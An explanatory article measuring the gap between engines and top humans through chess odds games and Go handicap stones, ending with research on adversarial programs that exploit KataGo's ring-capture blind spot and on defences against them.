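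Lc0's search was still a problem because it also drifts towards best play. It explores a tree of possible continuations, and each time it visits a position, it favours the replies that have turned out well for the side to move. After thousands of visits, nearly all of the search follows the opponent's strongest replies, and the evaluation becomes as pessimistic as an ordinary engine's. The developers therefore stopped the search early. According to Joshi, the best limits were about 20,000 positions per move at knight odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 800 at queen odds.

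The right limit also depends on how much the opponent can see. Benjamin won two of the three games on the first day, and Kaufman then raised the limit from 20,000 positions to 30,000. He had tuned the program to play grandmasters in rapid games, and he reasoned that a person with an hour would see more. Leela won the remaining five games 3–2. The higher limit then worked better in blitz as well, which Kaufman could not explain, since 15,000 had been best in tests against engines that imitate grandmasters.

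*Search-contempt*, Joshi's modification of the search, removes the need for such a low limit. At positions where the opponent is to move, the search works normally for the first N visits. After that it stops learning about the opponent's replies and picks among them at random, in the proportions it has recorded so far:

P(reply) = (number of the first N visits that went to this reply) / N

Suppose N is 10, and six of the first ten visits go to the best reply and four to a tempting mistake. Even if deeper search later shows that the mistake loses, 40% of further visits still go to it. So the program searches deeply for its own best moves but models the opponent as shortsighted.

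Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent.

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

Ordinary search got worse as it went from 800 to 20,000 positions, while search-contempt kept improving. If the percentages are treated as expected scores, the best search-contempt result is about 370 rating points above the best ordinary one. Joshi reports that the odds bots gained around 150 points against people online, so only part of the improvement against the test opponent carried over to human players.

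The resulting style relies partly on avoiding exchanges. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, explains that being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4, so even trades usually help the side with more material. Sadler noticed that the early bot still made exchanges when they removed an opponent's active piece, and that it used its pawns to shut in the opponent's remaining pieces. It also sacrificed more pawns to keep the initiative.

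One contributor to Kaufman's thread suspected that this amounts to setting traps for humans and would work less well against other engines. Kaufman disagreed. In tests against programs trained on human games, the odds bots did far better than any normal engine, and he thought the same was probably true to a lesser degree against traditional engines. He also expected the knight-odds network to beat any human in ordinary chess.

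Komodo was already much stronger than any human at ordinary chess when it lost 5–1 to Smerdon. Much of the later progress in odds games came from preparing an engine for opponents who make mistakes. A break-even handicap is therefore best read as a minimum. It is the largest head start an engine has overcome so far, and better preparation could raise it even if engines got no stronger at ordinary chess.

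### Nakamura, Jerusalem and the queen-for-knight challenge

In May 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, took on LeelaKnightOdds at 3+2. He won the first game, then drew two and lost thirteen of the next fifteen, for a final score of 2–14. The Elo formula turns that score into a rating difference:

D = 400 × log10(14/2) = 338

Leela without a knight performed 338 rating points above Nakamura with all his pieces. Kaufman thought the score slightly exaggerated the gap, because Nakamura wanted a second win and resigned some games in which he might have fought for a draw. A score of 13–3 would have meant a gap of 255 points. In the discussion with Guier, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025), Kaufman also said that other players from the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a single win, which corresponds to a gap of about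 550 points.

Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook. In the middle of the year he played 14 games at rook odds, again at 3+2, and lost 9.5–4.5, with two wins, five draws and seven losses. Leela's lead fell from 338 rating points to 130. Part of that drop came from the colours, because Nakamura had White in eight of the rook games and in none of the knight games. By Lc0's estimate, having White in an odds game is worth about 100 points, so having it in eight of 14 games would account for about 57 points of the drop. The remaining 150 points or so came from giving a rook instead of a knight.

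A more careful test took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025, at the classical time control of 90+30. The players sat together at a club, mostly used real boards, and could win prize money, which encouraged serious play and made cheating difficult. Lc0's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games at rook odds, against opponents with an average rating of 2166, for a performance rating of 2321. Leela played up to 12 games at once on a single graphics card, at blitz speed.

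No human won a rook-odds game against Leela with an accuracy below 97%, as calculated by Lichess using Stockfish, and some lost with 90% to 92%. Leela typically reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious human error made the game close, then won as the human made further small errors.

Leela's performance rating was higher against the nine titled players, at 2417. Kaufman says this is normal for the bots. Their settings suit an opponent strong enough to score 50%, so Leela often accepts an early draw by repetition while it is still behind, and weaker players are happy to take one. An amateur on the forum, rated 2082 on Lichess, drew five of his 14 rook-odds blitz games against the bot, several of them by locking the pawns together and moving his king back and forth.

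Queen-for-knight odds, in which Leela starts without its queen and its opponent without one knight, are a larger handicap than rook odds. In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score more than half the points in 30 consecutive blitz games at these odds. Lc0's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, mostly at 3+0 (three minutes per player with no added time). Kaufman then allowed 3+1, which adds one second per move. After several more days Jeffery Xiong, an American grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz, won the prize 20–14. The next best result was a 32–25 loss by the international master Felix Xie. Over more than 400 games at 3+1, Leela's performance rating was about 2614 on the FIDE classical scale.

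Kaufman opened a second challenge on 21 March 2026, with Leela missing both knights and a time control of 3+0. The prize was for the first titled player to reach a positive score with at least ten wins. Kaufman considered two knights a slightly larger handicap than a queen for a knight, but expected that the winner would again need to have passed a rating of 2700. A few days earlier, the Polish international master Kacper Drozdowski had beaten the bot convincingly in test games at 3+1, which he could not do at queen for knight.

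At full queen odds, Leela has a clear advantage over the strongest players only in bullet. Between November 2024 and January 2025, it scored 81% at 1+0 (one minute per player, with no added time per move) against opponents with Lichess bullet ratings above 3000. Kaufman found that even the best of them needed an extra second per move, or a second minute on the clock, to come out ahead. Nakamura drew his bullet match at these odds.

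### How much thinking time matters

Extra time mainly helps the side with more pieces. A person who is a rook ahead needs to avoid serious mistakes, and a few minutes of checking for tactics prevents many of them. Leela gains little from more time because its developers limit its search. When one forum member complained that the matches were really at knight and time odds, Kaufman agreed but said more time would have made Leela play worse.

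Navara's results against Leela worsened as the games got faster over a single afternoon. He won both games at 5+3, then scored 4.5 out of 6 at 3+2. He shortened the games further to give Leela better chances, and took only half a point from the two at 3+1. Liang scored 2.5 out of 4 in the slower games of his match and 2 out of 10 at 3+2. The Lc0 project estimated in early 2024 that the first knight-odds bot performed at about 2630 on the FIDE scale in games of 5+5 or slower and at about 2700 in blitz. Its bullet record of 178 wins, 2 draws and no losses was too one-sided to produce an estimate.

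Kaufman used the Jerusalem results to measure the effect over a wider range of time controls. In blitz, mostly at 3+2, Leela at rook odds had scored 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters from the world's top 50, a performance rating of 2909. Its performance rating in the classical games in Jerusalem was 2321, nearly 600 points lower. A usual estimate of the difference in ordinary chess is 500 points, so Kaufman concluded that odds games widen it. But the blitz opponents had an average rating of 2714, over 500 points higher than the players in Jerusalem, and Leela performs better against stronger opposition. When only the titled players in Jerusalem are counted, the difference is 492 points, about the same as in ordinary chess.

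Anyone strong enough to beat Leela in a slow game should be evenly matched with it at some faster time control. Kaufman suggested that Nakamura would need about 10+5 (10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move) to be even at knight odds. Another forum member objected that Nakamura would have to play 338 rating points better than at 3+2, which seemed too much. Kaufman accepted the objection and estimated that tripling the time adds roughly 200 points, but he still thought the match would be close.

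Whittington (2026), in *Queen for Knight challenge*, argued that blitz and bullet results prove nothing, since anyone can overlook something obvious at that speed. He wanted games of 30 minutes or an hour. Kaufman answered that few titled players would give up so much time for a small prize, and that computer help is harder to detect in slow online games. He also estimated that a strong grandmaster with three minutes plus one second per move plays about as well as a typical 2200-rated player with 30 minutes plus ten seconds per move. By that estimate, the blitz matches measure Leela's lead over the slow play of a 2200-rated player, which is much weaker than a grandmaster's play in slow games.

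### Break-even handicaps

The table combines Kaufman's estimates for classical games with the blitz results. His classical estimates are for games with 90 minutes per player plus 30 seconds per move. For 45 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, he adds about 100 points to the rating a player needs.

| Human player | Even handicap in classical games | Even handicap in blitz (3+1 or 3+2) |
|---|---|---|
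| One of the world's best, about 2800 | Less than a knight | More than a rook |
| Strong grandmaster, about 2600 | Knight | Queen for a knight |
| International master, about 2400 | Rook | About a queen |
| Strong club player, about 2000 | Two knights | More than a queen |

The entry for a rook in classical games has the best support, but the evidence is still thin. Leela's performance rating of 2417 against titled players comes from only 17 games, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2290 to 2600. The opponents' ratings may also have been too low. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and Sonas found in FIDE's data that improving juniors are often stronger than their ratings. If the opponents were on average 100 points stronger than their ratings, Leela's performance rating should be 100 points higher too.

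Leela won one, drew three and lost one of its five games at two-knight odds in Jerusalem, for a performance rating of only 1743. Three of the games were against players aged 12 or 13, and one of the draws followed a computer crash. Kaufman's estimate of 2000 for these odds is his guess for established adults.

There is very little evidence from classical games at knight odds. In Jerusalem, Leela won one such game against the top-rated player, an international master, and another against a player rated 2081. Benjamin's 4.5–3.5 win implies a 44-point advantage over Leela, which would put the break-even rating at about 2430 in January 2025. Search-contempt came into use later, and Joshi reports that it adds 150 points. That would raise the break-even rating to about 2580, close to Kaufman's 2600. The agreement may be partly luck, because Benjamin played only eight games and the 150 points come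 from online play. The choice of knight also matters. Benjamin drew 2–2 when Leela played without its kingside knight and won 2.5–1.5 when it played without its queenside knight. Nakamura faced Leela only without its kingside knight, which is the easier handicap for Leela.

Online games provide a much larger sample. The odds bots passed one million games on Lichess in December 2025, but most of these were casual, and the opponents' ratings came from several pools. Some people talked to an audience while playing or gave up early, which makes Leela look stronger. Undetected computer help would make it look weaker. Practice also affects the results. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and credited his later success partly to playing many bullet games at queen odds.

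The break-even handicaps can be compared only loosely with the rating gap in games without a handicap. Kaufman values a knight at the start of the game at about 3 pawns and a rook at about 4. If two knights count as 6, his classical estimates fit a straight line at 200 rating points per pawn. Extending that line to no handicap gives Leela a rating of about 3200 on the human scale, compared with the 3650 that CCRL gives Stockfish. However, Lc0's rule for its online bot is about 70 points per pawn, which would put Leela at only about 2800. That is Carlsen's level and clearly too low. The value of a pawn in rating points evidently changes with the size of the handicap and the strength of the players, as Elo warned, so we cannot yet tell from odds games how much of the engines' rating lead would appear against people.

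## Go with handicap stones: how many stones ahead AI is

Handicaps are easier to interpret in Go than in chess, because each extra stone is worth roughly the same number of points. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the world's top-ranked player, started with two handicap stones against the free engine KataGo and won the match 2–1. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that KataGo is about two stones ahead of the best human when the human has hours to think. Against other professionals in fast games, the best programs seem to be about three to five stones ahead.

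### Even games since 2016

AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Lee won the fourth game, as Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported. Go players generally regard that game as the last human win against a leading program on even terms, apart from games in which people exploited a specific weakness. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie of China, then ranked first in the world, 3–0. AlphaGo Zero, introduced later that year, learned only by playing against itself and won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee.

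Other companies soon had programs that could beat professionals. In January 2019 Shin, then 18, became the fifth professional to lose to HanDol, a program from the South Korean games publisher NHN Entertainment. Aju News quoted him as saying that his generation would find it difficult to win even if they worked hard.

These scores are weak evidence of the size of the gap. By the Elo formula, 4–1 corresponds to a lead of 241 points, but a player facing an equal opponent has a 19% chance of winning at least four games out of five, and a 12.5% chance of winning 3–0. The 100–0 result is more informative. A player who wins 97% of games has only about a 5% chance of winning a hundred in a row, so AlphaGo Zero's lead was probably above 600 points, though the score sets no upper limit.

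Win rates in Go also don't show how much better the stronger player is, because a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. A player who reliably gains a few points over a game of 250 moves can win almost every time. Measuring the gap in points requires giving the weaker player a head start.

### What a handicap stone is worth

The value of a stone can be worked out from komi, the points White receives for moving second. A fair komi is about 7 points, so without it the player who moves first is about 7 points ahead. If that player passed instead, they would be about 7 points behind, so an extra move at the start is worth about 14 points.

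In a "one-stone" handicap, Black simply moves first and White gets no komi, which gives Black a lead of 7 points. Each further stone adds about 14, so with n stones:

Black's lead = 14 × (n − ½)

In *Fun with sanrensei*, a forum thread by the Dutch amateur gennan, one participant recalled that statistics from Japanese professional games in the 1970s put the value of a handicap stone at slightly less than 14 points, for handicaps of up to nine stones. Gennan compared this figure with KataGo's estimates of Black's lead, and another participant looked for the komi that made each handicap game even according to KataGo.

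| Handicap stones | Lead by the 14-point rule | KataGo's estimate with no komi | Komi that makes the game even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 21 | 28 | 22 |
| 3 | 35 | 42 | 37 |
| 4 | 49 | 55 | 53 |
| 5 | 63 | 59 | 63 |

The last column is probably the better measure, because KataGo's estimates are more consistent when the game is close. On an empty board without komi, KataGo estimates that Black is 9 points ahead, but if White then receives 9 points, it estimates that Black is 3 points behind.

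A lead of 14 points is worth far more to a strong player than to a weak one. Weak players lose dozens of points with a single mistake, and the lead may switch between them many times. Strong players make smaller mistakes, so their final margins vary less and a small lead is more likely to last. The European ratings that Cauwet and colleagues reproduced can be converted into points if one rank equals one stone.

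| Players | Lead needed to win 75% of games |
|---|---|
| Weak amateurs | About 56 points (four ranks) |
| Strong amateurs | About 14 points (one rank) |
| KataGo against itself | About 7 points (first move without komi) |

A simple model describes the effect. Suppose that two equal players' final margins follow a bell-shaped curve with a standard deviation of σ points. If one of them starts L points ahead, then:

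chance of winning = Φ(L/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. A σ of 11 points gives a 74% chance of winning with a 7-point lead and 98% with a 22-point lead, close to KataGo's forecasts of 75% and 97%. In the same model, σ is about 21 points for the strong amateurs and 83 for the weak ones.

A hundred straight wins do not require an enormous lead in points. If the final margin had a standard deviation of 11 points, AlphaGo Zero would have needed an average lead of about 21 points, or a stone and a half, to win 97% of its games. The AlphaGo versions were probably less consistent than KataGo, which would make the lead larger.

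### Shin Jinseo against KataGo

The Hankyung Media Group held the match in Seoul to mark ten years since AlphaGo played Lee. Shin chose a two-stone handicap. He considered an even game against current AI impossible to win and expected three stones to favour him, but thought two were worth trying (이, 2026, *“2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*). He earned 50 million won per game and another 50 million for each win, plus a car if he won at least twice.

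Shin had five hours per game, after which he would have had to play each move within 30 seconds. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play every move within 20 seconds, and it could not calculate during Shin's turns. It ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, according to DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分*, an automatically generated news item. *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Efimenko, 2026) describes the stones and the extra time as a combined handicap meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

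| Game | Date (2026) | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

이 (2026) reported that evening in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* that Shin had resigned the first game, in which KataGo played an early move he had not expected. Shin had hoped before the match to win all three games, but now he thought even one win would be hard.

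Shin Jin-seo changed his approach for the second game. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that he chose the "flying dagger" opening, a long and heavily studied sequence of moves in one corner, to shrink the open part of the board. The sequence can last about 50 moves and fill a quarter of the board. Both sides know the best moves, so the weaker player has fewer chances to make mistakes and keeps the head start for longer. KataGo could have given up a few points to leave the sequence early and make the game more complicated, but it did not.

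Shin said afterwards that his opening plan had worked but the middle of the game put him under great pressure. At one point he thought he was losing, but he calmed down, found the right move and protected his lead to the end. KataGo's estimate of his winning chances reportedly never fell below 89%, though that estimate assumes he would play the rest of the game as well as KataGo.

This game lasted 299 moves according to the Chinese report, but 290 according to two Korean reports, 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, and 한 (2026), *신진서, AI 카타고에 2점 접바둑 승리, 기신전 승부 원점...카타고 첫 패*. It took about 4 hours and 50 minutes. KataGo made 145 of the moves and used at most 48 minutes, so Shin must have spent about four hours thinking.

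In the third game KataGo tried a different opening, and Shin again avoided complicated fights. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), he attacked on move 80, built a strong position from the top of the board to the centre, and turned it into territory. He then counted the score repeatedly and played safely. 천's *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다* (2026) reports that he won by 11.5 points after 221 moves.

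The next day Shin told 김 (2026), in *신진서 “AI를 이긴 것이 아니라… 격차를 줄였다는 확신”*, that he had gained confidence that humans could narrow the gap with AI, though he did not feel he had beaten it. He still thought a human could barely hold out in an even game. According to 이데일리's *“AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026), he also said he had played his own style instead of imitating AI and would like to try again on less favourable terms.

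### Reading the gap from the margins

The points that KataGo won back give an estimate of the gap, but it may be misleading. The two stones gave Shin an 18.5-point lead at the start, according to the figure reported for the third game. He won the second game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5, so KataGo gained 14 points in one and 7 in the other. The average of 10.5 points is less than the value of one stone. By the 14-point rule, the break-even handicap would be only about a stone and a quarter.

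This calculation leaves out the game that Shin lost, which makes KataGo look weaker than it was. Shin resigned that game, so it has no final score and his losing margin is a guess. If he was 16 points behind, his average margin over the three games was zero, and two stones was the right handicap. If he was further behind, he needed more than two.

The margins in the other two games are also unreliable. Players who are ahead often give up a point or two to remove a risk, which makes the final margin smaller, while players who are behind may gamble on moves that lose points if the opponent answers correctly, which makes it larger. KataGo gives some weight to the score but plays mainly to win, so the margin by which it loses is not a good measure of its strength.

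### What three games can support

Winning two games out of three is weak evidence about Shin's chances in a longer match.

| Shin's true chance of winning each game | Chance that he wins at least two of three |
|---|---|
| 10% | 3% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 84% |

The match therefore makes it unlikely that a player of Shin's strength has almost no chance of winning with two stones. Many people in the Go world had expected something close to that, and thought one win for Shin would be a success, because KataGo had overwhelmingly beaten other professionals at two stones. But the result doesn't show whether the handicap is too large or slightly too small, because a 95% confidence interval for Shin's chance of winning a game runs from 9% to 99%.

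If two stones did make the games even, KataGo's lead over Shin is roughly the rating value of two stones. Suppose that a top professional given two stones would score between 90% and 97% against an equally strong professional. Two stones would then be worth about 380 to 600 rating points, and Shin would score between 3% and 10% against KataGo without a handicap. The 90% and 97% figures are assumptions, because top professionals seldom give each other two stones in serious games.

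The two-stone gap is harder to interpret because KataGo had 20 seconds per move while Shin could think for as long as he liked. KataGo would have been stronger with five hours, but perhaps not by much, since it can examine tens of thousands of continuations in 20 seconds. A person gains much more from hours of thought, so the gap would probably be wider if both had 20 seconds.

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, wrote in 2020 that the program was very likely much stronger than the AlphaGo that beat Lee, and some players now put the best engines at least two stones above AlphaGo. If Shin is only two stones behind KataGo, as the match suggests, he should be about as strong as AlphaGo was in 2016. Perhaps the best humans have improved that much, partly by studying with AI. Or the gap between two engines may be smaller when they play people than when they play each other, as Kaufman argues for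 chess.

### Other professionals and faster games

Before Shin's match, Wu estimated that AI was about two stones ahead of the very best professionals at tournament-like time limits, if the human didn't use strategies aimed at a program's particular weaknesses. He found three or four stones believable for some weaker professionals, or for extremely fast games. These figures were a judgement based on experience. Shin's result is consistent with them but is a weak test of them.

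In 2024, Naoyuki Nakane, a Japanese professional 9 dan (the highest rank), played a longer series of twelve games against KataGo at 20 seconds per move. The handicap rose when he lost and fell when he won, which kept most of the games near the level where either side could win. *Besu poji besu way to go?* (Fairbairn, 2024) follows the series, which KataGo won 8–4.

| Nakane's handicap | Wins | Losses |
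|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 1 stone | 0 | 1 |
| 2 stones | 0 | 2 |
| 3 stones | 1 | 2 |
| 4 stones | 1 | 1 |
| 5 stones | 1 | 1 |
| 6 stones | 1 | 0 |

Nakane's break-even handicap was probably between three and five stones. He improved during the series, losing at four and five stones in the middle and winning at both near the end. He said he made a special effort in the tenth game, which suggests he had taken some earlier ones less seriously. In the eleventh, at four stones, he played for solid influence across the board and won by 7 points. Fairbairn thought this strategy could make Nakane almost certain to win at four stones, but not at three. Nakane then lost the last game, at three stones, by 4 points.

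Shin needed fewer stones than Nakane, but he also had far more time, so skill alone cannot explain the difference. Nakane has never won a major title. Shin is unusually strong even among champions. On one widely used rating list, he is about 120 rating points ahead of the next player, which predicts a score of 67% against that player. If the standard deviation of top professionals' margins is between KataGo's 11 points and the strong amateurs' 21, a 67% score corresponds to between a third and two thirds of a stone. The second-best player in the world should therefore need only a slightly larger handicap than Shin, although professionals further down the list would need more.

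Another test, "BlueSpot", took place on 14 April 2026. Its organisers gave few details about the program, which played several professionals online and adjusted the handicap after each game. Each side had five minutes, followed by three overtime periods of 30 seconds. The results come from xela (2026), in *Code Name*.

| Handicap | Professionals' wins | Program's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 3 stones | 0 | 1 (on time) |
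| 4 stones | 1 | 0 |
| 5 stones | 1 | 2 |
| 6 stones | 2 | 0 |

The program was apparently designed to win handicap games. Spectators thought its developers had trained it on human games, because it played many trick moves that a strong opponent could have punished. One spectator blamed both of the professionals' losses at five stones on mistakes that a professional would not normally make, and suspected a technical problem in the game lost on time. Seven fast games against a few professionals can't establish a break-even handicap. But the program's two wins at five stones, against players who should know how to use such a lead, suggest special training may matter in Go as it does for the chess engines that give odds.

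KataGo has little training of that kind. In some of its practice games against itself, one side can search up to eight times as much as the other, and the neural network receives this difference as an input. The side that searches more learns to steer towards positions where a shallower search goes wrong, and the other side learns to keep things simple. Both sides use the same network, so it soon learns to counter any trick that works too well. This teaches KataGo general ways to use an advantage in calculation, but not which moves people find hard.

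Wu thinks that KataGo plays too "honestly" when it gives a large handicap. He is fairly confident that, when giving more than six stones, professionals and top amateurs do better than KataGo against much weaker players, even though KataGo would beat them in an even game. To build a program for handicap games, he would start by modelling human play from the millions of games available online. KataGo is a general-purpose engine and was roughly even with Shin at two stones, so a program built to beat people might be able to give him three.

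### How much room is left above the engines

Before AlphaGo, people sometimes asked top professionals how many stones they would need against God, meaning a perfect player. A participant in xela's thread recalled an answer he thought came from Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century. With two stones the result would be uncertain, with three he would be quite sure to win, and with four he could bet his life on the game. Fairbairn remembered answers of three or four stones from Go Seigen and another champion, Rin Kaiho, and had never seen a higher number, but he was not sure they were serious. Other professionals said they understood only 1% of Go.

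These guesses require a stricter definition of perfect play than the usual one, which is never turning a won position into a lost one. White begins a handicap game in a lost position, so under the usual definition even a terrible move would count as perfect until Black made a mistake that gave White a winning position. The professionals presumably had in mind an opponent that always gets as many points as possible.

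If a top professional needs three or four stones against a perfect player and two against KataGo, then perfect play is one or two stones stronger than KataGo. One stone is worth about 14 points, and each side makes roughly 140 moves in a long game, so KataGo would have to lose an average of 0.1 points per move for the gap to be one stone, and 0.2 for it to be two. Errors of that size seem possible, but measuring them would require a player clearly stronger than KataGo.

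The most confident version of the guess, that two stones would make an even game, implies that perfect play is no stronger than KataGo. That is hard to believe, because KataGo was still improving in 2026 and its largest networks take up less than a gigabyte. A major release that summer added support for transformers, a network design that its developers describe as generally much stronger for the same amount of computing. Either the old champions underestimated perfect play or Shin is stronger than they were. If Shin is a full stone stronger, for example, the old champions would have needed three stones against KataGo, and a guess of four against God would put perfect play only one stone above KataGo.

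None of these professionals had faced an opponent much stronger than the best humans, so their answers are weak evidence. The answers also leave open whether God would aim for positions that confuse people, which might let God give a larger handicap and still win.

Even if Go engines can improve by only one more stone, their ratings could still rise a lot. If the standard deviation of the margins is 11 points, a player one stone (14 points) better than KataGo would win about 90% of even games against it, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 380 rating points. The margins would probably vary less at that level, which would make the rating lead even larger. Go lacks the draws that limit rating leads in chess, so engines could continue to gain hundreds of rating points while the handicap they can give a champion grows by only one stone.

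## Weaknesses that a rating does not show

A rating or handicap sums up a player in one number, but KataGo's strength depends on its opponent. In 2022 researchers trained a program that beat KataGo in 97% of games, though a novice could easily beat that program. A person then learned the program's method and used it to beat a KataGo bot that had started with nine handicap stones.

### When A beats B and B beats C

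The Elo system assumes that strength is *transitive*, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. It also predicts the margin, because when rating leads add up, the ratios of points multiply. If A outscores B by 10 to 1 and B outscores C by 10 to 1, A should outscore C by 100 to 1.

Ratings fail to predict results in rock paper scissors when one player always chooses rock, one always chooses paper and one always chooses scissors. Each player always beats one opponent and always loses to the other, so all three end up with the same rating. The rating formula therefore predicts a score of 50% in every pairing, but the actual score is always 0% or 100%.

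Most popular games fall in between. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed that such games have the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for general strength, and width for the number of cycles, like the one in rock paper scissors, among players of that strength. Players who are trying to lose sit at the narrow bottom. The shape is wide in the middle, where players have many styles and some styles counter others. Near the peak, style matters less, and a stronger player beats nearly everyone weaker.

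Czarnecki and colleagues proved the part about the wide middle. If each player can convey n bits of information through their moves before the result is settled, the game contains about 2^n strategies that can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including one enormous cycle. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. People are unlikely to play any of these, because they are designed to produce a prescribed pattern of results rather than to win. The narrow peak remains a hypothesis, which Czarnecki and colleagues supported with an analysis of nine games.

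### A program trained to beat KataGo

If cycles disappear near the highest level of play, a program as strong as KataGo should be part of very few. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for one by training an attacker program solely to beat KataGo.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, while the attacker played against fixed copies of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The attacker started from random play and first faced early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a stronger version or let KataGo search more deeply. To look ahead, the attacker used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies.

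The first successful attacker exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the attacker got KataGo to pass while the attacker was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the corrected version.

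The researchers trained another attacker against the corrected version, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. This attacker found a real mistake in KataGo's play and also worked against the original version.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

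Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans when it searches 4,096 positions. Searching more positions helps with its weaknesses but isn't a practical fix, because searching ten million takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The mistake concerns groups of stones that form a ring. A player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the attacker builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it, and the attacker then surrounds KataGo's ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save its ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the attacker captures the ring and takes a decisive lead.

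A score of 97.3% puts the attacker 623 points above KataGo by the Elo formula. Yet Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat the same attacker by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another, according to the project's records in *Human games*. The attacker was at some disadvantage because it predicted Wang's moves as if he were KataGo, but the researchers doubt that a better model of him would have changed the result. No three ratings can fit these results, because the novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo would beat the novice.

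They also fit badly with the simplest version of the spinning top, in which players fall into layers and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. A cycle can then exist only within one layer, so KataGo would have to share a layer with a novice. Wang and colleagues see this as a conflict with the claim that strong play is mostly transitive. The peak may instead be narrow, with KataGo further below it than its results against people suggested.

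Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then used the method without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot that was then the strongest available on the Go server KGS. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring but was too far behind to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start of about 119 points by the 14-point rule. Other players have since used the method against several more leading programs.

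*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues from such results that Go programs shouldn't be called "superhuman", because strong amateurs can beat them. One objection is that people didn't discover the method themselves but learned it from a program that had needed a great deal of computing to find it. But chess players also prepare with engines, and their wins still count. KataGo is superhuman against people who play ordinary Go, but it wasn't against an expert who had prepared for this weakness.

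Shin Jinseo's cautious wins in July 2026 did not appear to rely on this kind of attack, so the two-stone estimate describes KataGo's advantage in ordinary play.

### Attempts to remove the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new network searching only 32 positions per move won all 50 games against the original attacker. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against the same network searching 4,096 positions per move.

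In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences, and trained new attackers against each.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Best new attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from hand-made positions (KataGo, December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with more positions (KataGo, May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
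| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91% came from a new mistake unrelated to rings. KataGo needlessly let the attacker capture two stones and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid a move that repeats an earlier board position. KataGo's network receives a list of the moves this rule forbids, so it had the information needed to avoid the mistake. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

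In the nine-round defence, the researchers alternately trained the defender against the latest attacker and the attacker against the improved defender. The final defender beat every attacker it had trained against, but the next attacker could still beat it with a different kind of ring. To a person, the differences between these rings are subtle, and none is much harder to defend against than the others. The defender's training evidently did not carry over from one kind of ring to another.

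KataGo's developer suggested that the weakness might come from its convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbouring areas. The network might have learned a local test for whether a group is safe, one that fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this idea by training a program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. The program reached roughly the level of top humans when searching 32,768 positions per move, but it had the same weakness. They now suspect that the cause is training through self-play, because an opponent with the same misunderstanding seldom exploits it.

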